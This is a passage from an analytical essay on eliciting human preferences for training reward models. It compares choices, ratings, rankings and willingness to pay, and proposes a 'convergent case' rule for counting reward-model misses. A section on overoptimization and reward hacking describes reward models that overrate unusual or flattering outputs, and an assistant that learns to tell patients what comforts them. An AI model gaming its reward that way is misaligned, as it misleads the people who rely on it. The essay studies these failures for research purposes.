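Ratings and choices conflicted mostly on pairs with close ratings. The average gap between the two ratings was smaller when the choice contradicted them than when it confirmed them, and people making choices also disagreed with each other more on the contradictory pairs. Noise and vague preferences would each produce this pattern.

Bansal and colleagues asked some annotators to explain their answers. In one example, annotators choosing between two responses favored one because it was dense and found the other dull, while those rating the responses marked the dense one down for departing from the instructions. The abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which the denser response got higher ratings but annotators choosing between responses favored accuracy. These few explanations suggest that people used different criteria, but they don't show a consistent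 direction of bias.

The responses people chose and the ones they rejected both averaged 49.5 words, so length does not explain the agreement that remained. The averages may match because the researchers capped the length of the responses, so the result may not hold for ordinary chatbot answers.

In a third format, people saw both responses together but still rated each from 1 to 7. These paired ratings ordered the responses differently from single ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. Both formats used the same scale, so the difference between choosing and rating cannot fully explain the disagreement. Seeing the responses together may have changed what people noticed, as it did in Hsee's experiments. But ties probably also inflate the 58%, and without a second round of single ratings, we cannot tell how much of it is noise.

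### The same people, asked twice in one format

Ghafouri and colleagues examined whether individual annotators were consistent within a single format. They used two existing datasets. In PRISM, people wrote prompts and rated the responses of several language models. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They looked for pairs of identical or similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

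By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median PRISM annotator was reportedly inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, which is compatible with the overall rate of 19.9% only if the less consistent half of annotators contributed few pairs, at most about 240 of the 683. The typical annotator's rate would then be based on very little data.

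The figure for PluriHarms is hard to interpret for a different reason. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in 392 of the 673 cases, so a person who scored those prompts 20 points apart may have been right. In the 281 cases they judged equivalent, 29.2% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

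These are changes in scores, and a score can change without a change in preference. Someone who rates two responses 80 and 70 one day and 60 and 50 the next has ranked them the same way both times. The most relevant result for order is that when one prompt in a pair was more harmful, people scored the wrong prompt higher by more than 15 points in only 7.9% of cases.

### Sorting inconsistent answers into types

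Ghafouri and colleagues propose four types of annotation, each calling for different treatment. They applied the scheme to 44 cases in PRISM where one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points.

| Type | Cases | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting | Exclude it or give it less weight |
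| Constructed preference | 14 | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | Scores of 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, not fully settled | 1 | Scores of 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | Use it for training |

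The researchers distinguish the first two types by their own judgment of the content. They class an inconsistency as a non-attitude if the response gives people no plausible reason to have a preference, and as a constructed preference if people could reasonably evaluate the response in several ways. Their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude therefore follows largely from the definition. The scores would look the same if someone had constructed a new preference each time they saw the greeting.

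People may also change a score for an ordinary reason, such as seeing the response next to different alternatives. In PRISM, people rated up to four responses to their first prompt, using a slider that showed no numbers (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, *PRISM-X*, 2026). A plain greeting might deserve a high score next to three worse ones and a low score next to three better ones. The 44 cases also include only inconsistent ratings, so we can't conclude that 57% of all annotations are non-attitudes.

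Inconsistency can still affect the labels developers use. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent annotators, the majority label changed for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased toward leniency and doesn't cancel out as random noise would.

Part of this relationship may come from the scale. A person who scores almost every prompt near 100 cannot have two scores far apart, so they will look consistent for that reason alone. Removing half the annotators at random would also change some majority labels, so the 18.6% should be compared with the result of random removal. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering annotators this way would produce better reward models.

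Consistency checks that compare ratings with other ratings are near the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum between reliability and validity. They can detect people whose ratings change from one time to the next, but not people who give the same ratings each time and would choose the option they rated lower if asked to pick between two.

### Experts judging paintings

Research on images has come closer to comparing the same person's answers across formats. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists, five for each of three kinds of painting, to judge 150 Chinese paintings. The specialists rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same five qualities.

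Experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between their rankings averaged .795 for comparisons and .697 for ratings. The comparisons took about 108 hours and the ratings about 7, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still produced more agreement when they equalized the number of judgments. All five experts gave the same answer on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 28.7% when the researchers inferred their answers from the ratings.

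Higher agreement between experts does not make comparison the more valid format. If comparing two paintings draws everyone's attention to the same obvious feature, the experts will agree more whether or not they care about that feature. It would be more useful to know how often each expert's own ratings and comparisons match. The same people did both tasks, so the data could show this, but the paper's main results concern agreement between experts. The paper also wrongly describes Bansal and colleagues' ratings and choices as coming from the same annotators.

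Zhao and colleagues then combined the two formats into a single score for each painting. The comparisons set the order, and a few ratings that experts agreed on set the scale. Two statistical methods gave almost identical scores, with a rank correlation of .995. This shows only that the choice of statistical method made little difference. It isn't evidence that the elicitation methods converge, because both calculations used the same comparisons and ratings.

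### AI judges and irrelevant features

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and the feedback format can affect how easily an irrelevant feature changes a judge's verdict. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two responses a judge favored, had another model rewrite the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and then asked the judge again. Averaged over four judges, the verdict flipped about 35% of the time when the judge compared the responses and about 9% of the time when it scored each one separately.

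Some of the robustness of separate scores could be insensitivity, so it doesn't establish that they are better. In another part of the study, the researchers used responses that followed the instructions equally well but differed in style. Separate scores were tied for 85% to 93% of these pairs, depending on the judge, while direct comparisons produced ties for 2% to 7%. The ties were correct, since the judges were told to consider only whether the responses followed the formatting rules. But a judge that gives most responses the same score is also hard to flip. And in the open-ended conversations where the researchers measured flips, some of the rewritten responses may actually have been better.

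A judge's tie rate also depends on how researchers count ties. Bansal and colleagues recorded ties in 47.1% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons, partly because they counted a tie whenever the model changed its answer after they swapped the order of the responses. The percentage agreement between formats therefore means little without the rule for ties.

In a test of convergence, a choice and a rating could disagree because style affects only the choice. They could also agree because the style of one response was strong enough to affect both.

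### What people would pay for a better answer

Few researchers have asked people to put a price on a chatbot's answer. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) did so in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* because choices don't record how much better one answer is than another. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better wording on two others. Model B wins two comparisons out of three, although most people would rather have model A.

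No training method can always find the best model from choices alone. The proof uses two models, each better than the other on one of two prompts, and two people who make the same choice on each prompt. One person cares mainly about the first prompt and the other mainly about the second, so they prefer different models even though their choice data are identical. Any method that uses only the choices must select the same model for both people, and will be wrong for one of them.

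Five annotators stated their willingness to pay (WTP) for improvements across more than 25,000 pairs of responses. They reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer per pair than just choosing the better response. In one example, an annotator valued replacing an error message with a real answer at 6.34, and in another, replacing a chatty explanation with a more formal one at 0.13.

This dataset cannot be used to test whether prices and choices agree, because each annotator priced the move from the response they judged worse to the one they judged better. The price therefore measures only how much better they thought it was. In a fair test, annotators would price each response separately, ideally on another day, so that someone could choose A but offer more for B.

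One of Whitfill and Slocum's smaller experiments does compare prices with a separate judgment. Annotators priced the improvements on three prompts, then said which of two models, differing only on those prompts, they preferred overall. A price-based method picked a model the annotator liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for a choice-based method. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the price-based method was right 44 times and the choice-based method 16 times. These add up to more than 48 because either answer counted as right when the annotator was indifferent.

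This is good evidence that the size of the prices is informative. It is weaker evidence that a preference exists independently of the task, because the same annotators had just priced the improvements and could have added up their own figures.

### One study with four methods

Kirk and colleagues come closest to the full test. They invited 530 people from PRISM back two years later to talk to four language models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary model, and another was trained further on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third was trained on the participant's own ratings as well, and the fourth was given instructions describing the participant.

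Each person held conversations on four topics. They wrote an opening prompt, saw a response from each of four models and chose the one they liked best. After talking to all four models for at least two minutes, they ranked the models, rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. The payment question used a hypothetical version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure and came after a comprehension check.

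Across the whole group, the four methods put the models in the same order.

| Model | Chosen after the opening prompt | Odds of being ranked first, relative to the ordinary model | Rating, relative to the ordinary model | WTP per week, relative to the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the person's own ratings | 31.8% | 1.7 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | 1.6 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
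| Ordinary | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | 0.8 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Even the spacing is similar, with each rating point corresponding to 6 to 8 cents a week. The top two models are close, though, and the rankings do not clearly separate them.

The methods agreed much less for individuals than for group averages, as in Krabbe and colleagues' study of health states. A person's ratings and WTP put the same model first in 72.3% of cases, the highest figure for any two methods. Ratings and rankings did so in 68.8% of cases, compared with 25% for two random picks. Over the whole order of four models, Kendall's tau between a person's ratings and rankings averaged .57, which means they put about 79% of pairs in the same order if there were no ties.

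Kirk and colleagues use the match between ratings and rankings to measure how consistent people are. But without repeated answers, we can't tell how much of the disagreement is noise. If people repeating either task ordered 79% of pairs the same way both times, noise alone would explain the disagreement. That rate is plausible, since Zhao and colleagues' experts gave the same answer to between 78% and 93% of the comparisons they saw twice.

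The true agreement may also be lower than these figures suggest. People gave the ratings, rankings and prices one after another, about conversations they had just finished, so they could easily make their answers match. The first choice was about a single response, while the later answers were about a whole conversation, so someone could like a model's opening and later find the model tiresome without being inconsistent.

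### Whether the four methods measured preference

Kirk and colleagues also asked people which opening response felt most personalized. In 79.4% of cases, it was the same response they preferred. That is higher than the agreement between any two methods of asking about preference. These results do not meet Campbell and Fiske's third criterion, which requires measures of the same trait by different methods to agree more than measures of different traits by the same method.

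This result means that agreement among the four methods is not enough to show that they measured preference rather than a general good impression. But it is not yet a clear failure. People may like a response because it feels personal, in which case the two traits are related. Percentages for favorite models are also not correlations, and people answered the two questions about the same responses, while the comparison between methods sometimes involved a longer conversation.

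The formats may also agree because people respond to the same cue, length, in each of them. Each additional 100 characters in an opening response multiplied the odds that a person would choose it by 1.57. Longer conversations also had higher ratings and a better chance of ranking first, although people may have talked more to the models they liked. Controlling for length considerably reduced the differences between models. The model trained with a person's own ratings still had an advantage on all three measures, so length was not the only reason people favored it.

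People's behavior during the conversations agreed much less with their stated preferences. Which model they spoke to first and how much they wrote to a model matched their stated favorites in only about 30% to 39% of cases. Because these behaviors are very different from answering a survey, agreement would have been strong evidence that the preferences exist. Disagreement is less informative, because someone may write more to a model that keeps misunderstanding them.

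GPT-4o could not replace individual participants, either. Kirk and colleagues gave it each person's profile and conversation transcripts and asked it to rank the models as that person would. It reproduced the group's results well but named the person's favorite only 40.1% of the time. Developers therefore can't treat a simulated user's answer as another way of asking the same person.

### Data for a full test

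No published dataset appears to meet every requirement of the test. The two nearest have different gaps.

| Requirement | Kirk and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Several methods for each person | Choice, ranking, rating and WTP | Choice and rating |
| The same options throughout | No, first a response and then a conversation | Yes |
| Separate sessions | No, for ranking, rating and WTP | Yes, with two days between them |
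| Repeated questions | They use ratings against rankings instead | 10 paintings and 30 pairs for each expert |
| More than one trait | Preference, engagement and personalization | Five aesthetic qualities |
| Real payments | No | No prices |

Researchers who combine feedback formats usually assume that every format reflects the same underlying value, although these data could test that assumption. For example, Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, use a mixture of ratings and comparisons to find the best few options. Their model assumes that a single hidden value for each option produces both kinds of answer. If people weigh qualities differently when comparing options than when rating them, no such value exists, and collecting more answers would not reveal the problem.

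Researchers could do some of the missing analysis without new participants. Kirk and colleagues measured both preference and perceived personalization by choice, ranking and rating, so their data could fill a small multitrait-multimethod matrix. Zhao and colleagues plan to release their raw annotations. With those, researchers could check how often each expert's ratings and comparisons agree, and use the repeated answers to estimate the expected noise. They could also test whether an expert's ratings of composition match that expert's comparisons of composition better than comparisons of color.

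For chatbot answers, someone would still have to collect new data, using the protocol described earlier and measuring at least one other trait, such as length or popularity. Measuring preference alone would take about two hours per person in the design with seven prompts and three answers to each. Kirk and colleagues' participants spent 52 minutes on average, so a first study might recruit fewer people and spend more time with each.

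## Limiting claims of proxy failure to cases where the methods agree

Researchers usually test a reward model by comparing its scores with people's choices, and they count every contradiction as an error. Under the proposed rule, they would count a contradiction as a missed preference only when the elicitation methods agree. The procedure below extends published work.

### The procedure and its three verdicts

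1. Draw pairs of outputs at random from the kind of prompts the claim is about, leaving out any pairs the reward model learned from.
2. Write down the rule for a convergent case before anyone looks at the model's scores.
3. Collect each person's answers by every method, twice.
4. Mark the convergent cases, where all eight answers favor the same output.
5. Compare the reward model's ranking with the convergent cases alone.
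6. Report the miss rate together with the coverage.

A comparison here means one person's view of one pair, so the same pair can be convergent for Ana and not for Ben. Each comparison gets one of three verdicts:

- **Hit:** the case is convergent, and the reward model gives the favored output the higher score.
- **Miss:** the case is convergent, and the reward model gives the favored output the lower score.
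- **Undetermined:** the case is not convergent, whatever the reward model's scores are.

With h hits, m misses and u undetermined comparisons, the two quantities to report are:

miss rate = m / (h + m)

coverage = (h + m) / (h + m + u)

The share of all comparisons in which researchers can show a miss is the share where the elicitation methods agree, multiplied by the share of those where the reward model contradicts the agreed preference. Where the methods disagree, the verdict is undetermined and counts neither for nor against the reward model.

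### An example with 100 pairs

Suppose one person judges 100 pairs, and the reward model's ranking contradicts the person's choice in 33 of them. The elicitation methods agree on only 46 of the pairs, and the ranking contradicts the person's choice in nine of those.

| | Model agrees with the choice | Model contradicts the choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent | 37 (hits) | 9 (misses) | 46 |
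| Not convergent | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

An ordinary evaluation would report an error rate of 33%. Under the rule, an evaluation would report a miss rate of 19.6% at 46% coverage and leave 24 contradictions undetermined. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, about 11% to 33%, because it is based on only 46 cases.

A critic of the model can no longer cite those 24 contradictions as missed preferences, nor can its developer cite the 30 agreements on the other undetermined pairs as successes. If the person had a preference in all 54 undetermined pairs, the model could have missed anywhere from nine to 63 preferences in total. The ordinary figure of 33 is correct only if every choice revealed the person's preference.

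Asking twice with each method makes it unlikely that a pair without a preference will pass the strict rule by luck. Even if the person had no preference in any of the 54 undetermined pairs, we would expect fewer than one other such pair to have passed. With only one answer per method, the 54 undetermined pairs could be what remains of about 62 pairs without a preference, eight of which passed by luck. The model would contradict about four of those eight, so nearly half of the nine misses could be spurious.

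### Two trained systems, judged by choices and by ratings

The same reasoning applies to claims about whole systems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices. They used each reward model to select the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 553 new instructions. They then compared the resulting rating-trained and choice-trained systems with ordinary Alpaca-7B.

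People then judged all three systems against an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When they chose between responses, ordinary Alpaca won 33.9% of the time, the rating-trained system 39.2% and the choice-trained system 45.1%, with ties counting as half a win. People also rated the responses, and the higher-rated one counted as the winner. The table shows differences in win rates in percentage points, with rough 95% intervals calculated from the number of instructions.

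| Claim | Judged by choices | Judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The choice-trained system beats ordinary Alpaca | +11.2 (5.5 to 16.9) | +4.3 (−1.6 to 10.2) |
| The rating-trained system beats ordinary Alpaca | +5.3 (−0.4 to 11.0) | +5.0 (−0.9 to 10.9) |
| The choice-trained system beats the rating-trained one | +5.9 (0.1 to 11.7) | −0.7 (−6.6 to 5.2) |

These intervals treat the win rates as independent. They are probably too wide, because the systems answered the same instructions and some instructions were presumably hard for all of them.

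Both methods indicate that selection by a reward model improved the responses, although they may not agree on how much. The evidence is stronger for the choice-trained system. Its gain averages about 8 points across the two methods, and the interval excludes zero even if the methods made exactly the same errors. For the rating-trained system, the average gain is about 5 points, and the interval just includes zero under the same pessimistic assumption.

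Whether training on choices works better than training on ratings is undetermined. Someone who looked only at the choices could report that the rating-trained reward model was a worse proxy for what people want, but the ratings do not support this.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each way of judging favors the system trained on the same kind of feedback. The human results are weak evidence for this. The choice-trained system's advantage is 6.6 points larger under choices than under ratings, but the interval runs from about −2 to 15. GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments provide more evidence. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different kind of reward model, GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices favored the choice-trained system by 3.4 points and its ratings favored the rating-trained one by 5.7. The pattern also held when they trained Alpaca on the selected responses, and when they converted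 the ratings into choices before training.

However, GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the feedback for training. If it favors different responses when rating than when choosing, each system would learn to produce the kind favored under its own training method, which would help it win when the evaluation used the same method. That advantage would be method variance, not evidence of which system people would rather use.

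### A version that needs no true preference

Economists have developed a similar rule without assuming that people have true preferences. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define an unambiguous choice relation, written P\*:

A P\* B if the person never chooses B when A is available.

"Never" covers every situation the economist considers relevant. These situations can differ in the other options on offer and in what Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions. Ancillary conditions are features that may affect what someone chooses but shouldn't affect how we evaluate the result, such as the order of the options or an arbitrary number shown beforehand. If someone chooses A over B in one situation and B over A in another, the relation doesn't rank A and B.

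They argue that we should respect choices "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else." They also prove that P\* never produces a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, provided people have made choices from every finite set of options. Convergent cases can't produce a cycle either, because one of the methods is ranking, and a single ranking can't contain a cycle.

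The two rules differ in what they count as a choice. A rating is not a choice if nothing depends on it, but if researchers attach real consequences to it, as the protocol recommends, it helps decide what the person gets. Choice, rating, ranking and willingness to pay (WTP) are then four ways of choosing, and the method is an ancillary condition. A convergent case is only a limited test of whether A P\* B, because it uses eight answers rather than covering every possible situation.

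Someone who is not persuaded by the argument from agreement can therefore still use the rule. For them, a miss means that the reward model ranked B above A even though the user picked A with every elicitation method. That is a good reason to change the model, whether or not the user had a preference beforehand. But they can't claim that the model failed to learn a preference that already existed.

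This version doesn't remove the problem of shared cues. If an annotator always picks the longer answer because they mistake length for thoroughness, the longer answer is unambiguously chosen. Bernheim and Rangel would allow researchers to exclude choices when there is evidence that people misunderstood their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain, who are sometimes hit by cars because they look only to the left before crossing, not because they want to step in front of a car. Researchers could similarly exclude a choice if a short quiz shows that the annotator had overlooked a factual error.

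Adding a fifth method cannot increase the number of pairs that P\* ranks, so it would lower coverage or leave it unchanged. Researchers could try to raise coverage by asking people which of their conflicting answers should count, as the interviewers in Norway did with rankings and payments for health programs. Bernheim and Rangel object that such an answer is just another choice. Giving it priority over the others would need a separate justification, and asking people to choose again would repeat the problem.

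Bernheim later wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that he no longer completely agrees with all his earlier positions, including some from the 2009 article.

### Convergent cases are easier

The strict rule mostly keeps easy comparisons, which a reward model is more likely to rank correctly. The model may therefore miss preferences less often in pairs where the methods agree than in the remaining pairs.

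*Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) studies the same problem in people's decisions. Suppose 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do so when they have to opt out. If making an option the default never makes anyone less likely to choose it, then 40% would agree under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% would go along with the default. Among the 75% who choose the same way under both policies, 53% (40 out of 75) prefer to share their data. But the figure for all customers could be anywhere from 40% to 65%.

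The inconsistent people may well differ from the rest. Goldin and Reck studied enrollment in a company pension plan and found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly and positively related to their preference for joining. Treating the consistent employees as typical would have understated how many employees wanted to join.

They describe two ways to go beyond the consistent group, and both could also be used with reward models. The first is to adjust for observable differences. In the example with 100 pairs, suppose other people's ratings are far apart for 30 of the convergent pairs and close for the other 16, and the model misses three of the 30 and six of the 16. If 44 of the 54 undetermined pairs have close ratings and the same miss rates apply, the model misses an estimated 32% of the undetermined pairs, compared with 19.6% of the convergent ones.

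The second is to make people more consistent without changing what they prefer. Researchers could give some annotators, chosen at random, more time. Suppose this raises coverage from 46% to 58%, and the number of misses per 100 pairs from nine to 14. If extra time only adds convergent cases, the 12 new ones include five misses, a rate of 42%. This provides some evidence about harder pairs without assuming that they resemble the easy ones.

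Both approaches assume that a preference exists in the inconsistent cases, as Goldin and Reck do for everyone they study. This assumption is reasonable for pensions, since most people would be better off either joining or not joining. But people may have no preference between two nearly identical chatbot greetings, so an extrapolated miss rate should always appear separately from the measured one.

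### Optimization changes the outputs

A reward model that does well on ordinary outputs can still do badly on the outputs that training with it produces. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxies on its verdicts, then used each proxy to select the best of n responses. The average gold score of the selected responses, measured from the score without selection, followed a simple formula:

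gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far selection has moved the distribution of responses, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls, and the gain is gone when d reaches α/β. d is about 1.8 when selecting the best of 64 responses and about 2.4 when selecting the best of 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

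Simple noise can't explain the decline. If the proxy score were the sum of a normally distributed gold score and independent, normally distributed noise, responses with higher proxy scores would still have higher gold scores on average. The errors must be of another kind. For instance, selection may find unusual responses that the proxy greatly overrates.

Later researchers have found the same problem with other kinds of training. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports overoptimization even in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues calculate how far a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of data. In their theory, the KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies an increase of about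 2.3.

Like Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues use a single gold model as the standard, so coverage in both sets of experiments is 100%, apart from exact ties. When people provide the judgments, optimization could also change how well the methods agree. Coverage may fall if the outputs become strange and hard to compare. It may also rise for a bad reason, if optimization makes some outputs long and confident and people respond to those features under every method.

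Researchers therefore need to measure agreement again on the optimized outputs. They could use the reward model to select the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256 responses to each prompt, with each larger set containing the smaller one, and ask people to compare the winner from each set with the winner from the next. The reward model never gives the later winner a lower score. If the two scores differ and the elicitation methods agree that someone prefers the earlier winner, the reward model has missed that preference.

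Suppose the miss rate is 25% when going from 4 to 16 responses, 40% from 16 to 64, and 55% from 64 to 256. In the last step, people more often prefer the output that the reward model scored lower, so the developer should stop at 64. But if coverage has fallen from 50% to 15% by that step, the developer has much less evidence for this decision and should collect more answers before relying on it.

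### Contested questions of value

People may answer least consistently about politics, harm and other questions of value, where a reward model's mistakes could matter most. In the 100-pair example, suppose half the pairs concern practical tasks and the other half questions of value.

| | Pairs | Convergent | Misses | Coverage | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | 50 | 36 | 5 | 72% | 14% |
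| Questions of value | 50 | 10 | 4 | 20% | 40% |

The overall miss rate of 19.6% mostly describes practical tasks. The rate for questions of value is twice as high, but it is based on only ten convergent cases, so its confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%. Researchers should report both quantities separately for each topic, or readers will take good performance on emails as evidence of good performance on politics.

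Leaving out inconsistent answers can also change the apparent values of a group, as it did for the harm ratings Ghafouri and colleagues studied. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the rule is less likely to exclude mainly one kind of person, although they couldn't rule out small effects.

People can disagree about a question even when each of them has a definite preference. If Ana firmly prefers one answer about abortion and Ben firmly prefers the opposite, both comparisons are convergent. When people split 60 to 40 and all of them are consistent, a reward model that gives each answer a single score must miss at least 40% of their preferences. The rule makes this conflict visible, and more data will not remove it. Coverage falls only when individuals answer inconsistently.

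Developers still have to decide what their systems should do in those undetermined cases. They can consult experts, let people discuss the issue before answering, or adopt an explicit policy and defend it. They should not describe the result as learned from people's preferences.

### How a developer could misuse the rule

A developer who wants a low miss rate has an incentive to call failures undetermined. In the 100-pair example, suppose the developer looks at the nine misses and finds a reason to question five, perhaps because the annotator answered quickly. Reclassifying them as undetermined leaves four misses in 41 cases. The miss rate halves to 9.8%, while coverage falls only from 46% to 41%.

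Reporting coverage doesn't expose this trick, because a five-point drop looks harmless. Researchers can prevent it by fixing the exclusion rule in advance and having someone who can't see the reward model's scores apply it. If the rule excludes quick answers, it should exclude them for hits as well as misses. Bernheim and Rangel similarly want economists to state openly which choices they exclude and to justify the exclusions with objective criteria where possible.

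Reporting coverage does reveal a cruder trick, in which a developer adds a method so confusing that people answer it at random. One random answer per pair would halve coverage to about 23% and reduce the number of misses from nine to four or five. The miss rate would stay about the same on average, because random answers remove hits and misses in equal proportion. The number of misses is therefore a poor measure on its own.

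Publishing the 24 undetermined contradictions lets outsiders ask different annotators about the same pairs, or test whether the contradictions share a feature. For example, if the reward model favors the more flattering output in 20 of the 24, it probably has a bias toward flattery, even if nobody can show that it missed a preference in any one pair.

Low coverage also weakens a developer's claim that a system is aligned with people's preferences. At 10% coverage, there is no good evidence about preferences in the other 90% of comparisons, so the developer cannot claim success there.

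### Failures that need no preference test

If a chatbot gives the wrong date for an election, the answer is false whatever anyone prefers. A reward model that scores that answer above a correct one has failed as a proxy for accuracy, and researchers can establish this by looking up the date. The same applies to code that doesn't run and a summary that leaves out something the instructions required.

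If an annotator favors a false answer under every method because it sounds more confident, a reward model that scores that answer higher agrees with the annotator but still rewards a falsehood. Ghafouri and colleagues worry about a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. Comparing the four methods would not reveal this kind of failure, even if they agreed perfectly.

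Researchers should therefore say what the reward model was supposed to be a proxy for before they test it. The rule only restricts claims about preferences, so a developer can't use an undetermined verdict to excuse a false statement. Critics also can't treat the statement's falsity as proof that people preferred the true one.

### Strict verdicts or graded weights

The strict rule treats a pair with seven matching answers out of eight the same as a pair with four. An alternative is to weight each comparison by the probability that the person prefers the output chosen in most answers. Suppose people have a preference in half of all pairs, favor either output equally often, and make independent errors in 10% of their answers. The table gives the resulting weights and invented results for the same 100 pairs.

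| Answers for the favored option | Weight | Pairs | Pairs the model ranks the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | .98 | 46 | 9 |
| 7 of 8 | .86 | 20 | 6 |
| 6 of 8 | .40 | 14 | 5 |
| 5 of 8 | .07 | 12 | 5 |
| 4 of 8 | 0 | 8 | – |

The weighted miss rate is the total weight of the pairs the model ranks the other way divided by the total weight of all pairs, which comes to about 24%. The total weight is 69, so the equivalent of coverage is 69%. This method uses more of the data than the strict rule does and includes more of the difficult pairs.

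But the weights depend heavily on the assumptions. If there is a 10% chance that people without a preference follow a single cue in every answer, the weight for eight matching answers falls to .80. The weight for seven rises slightly to .87, because following a single cue would have produced eight. Pairs with full agreement would then count for less than pairs with one exception.

Weighting pairs by the number of matching answers also treats different problems alike. A pair gets a weight of .40 whether two answers were careless or two prices consistently favored the other output. Under the strict rule, the pair is undetermined in both cases, and researchers can investigate the reason before counting any part of it as a miss.

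The strict rule is better for a public claim that a reward model missed people's preferences, because readers can check it without accepting a statistical model. The weighted figure can appear beside it to show whether the harder pairs change the result. Graded weights may be more useful for training a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference.

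Training only on convergent cases may reduce the achievable gain only modestly. Under the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, keeping 46% of 300,000 comparisons would reduce it by only about 3% when data is the limiting factor. If collecting eight answers costs eight times as much as collecting one, the same budget would yield about 17,000 convergent cases, and the gain would be about 12% smaller. These estimates assume that the discarded comparisons are no more informative than the ones kept, which may be wrong because convergent cases are mostly easy and a reward model may learn more from difficult ones.
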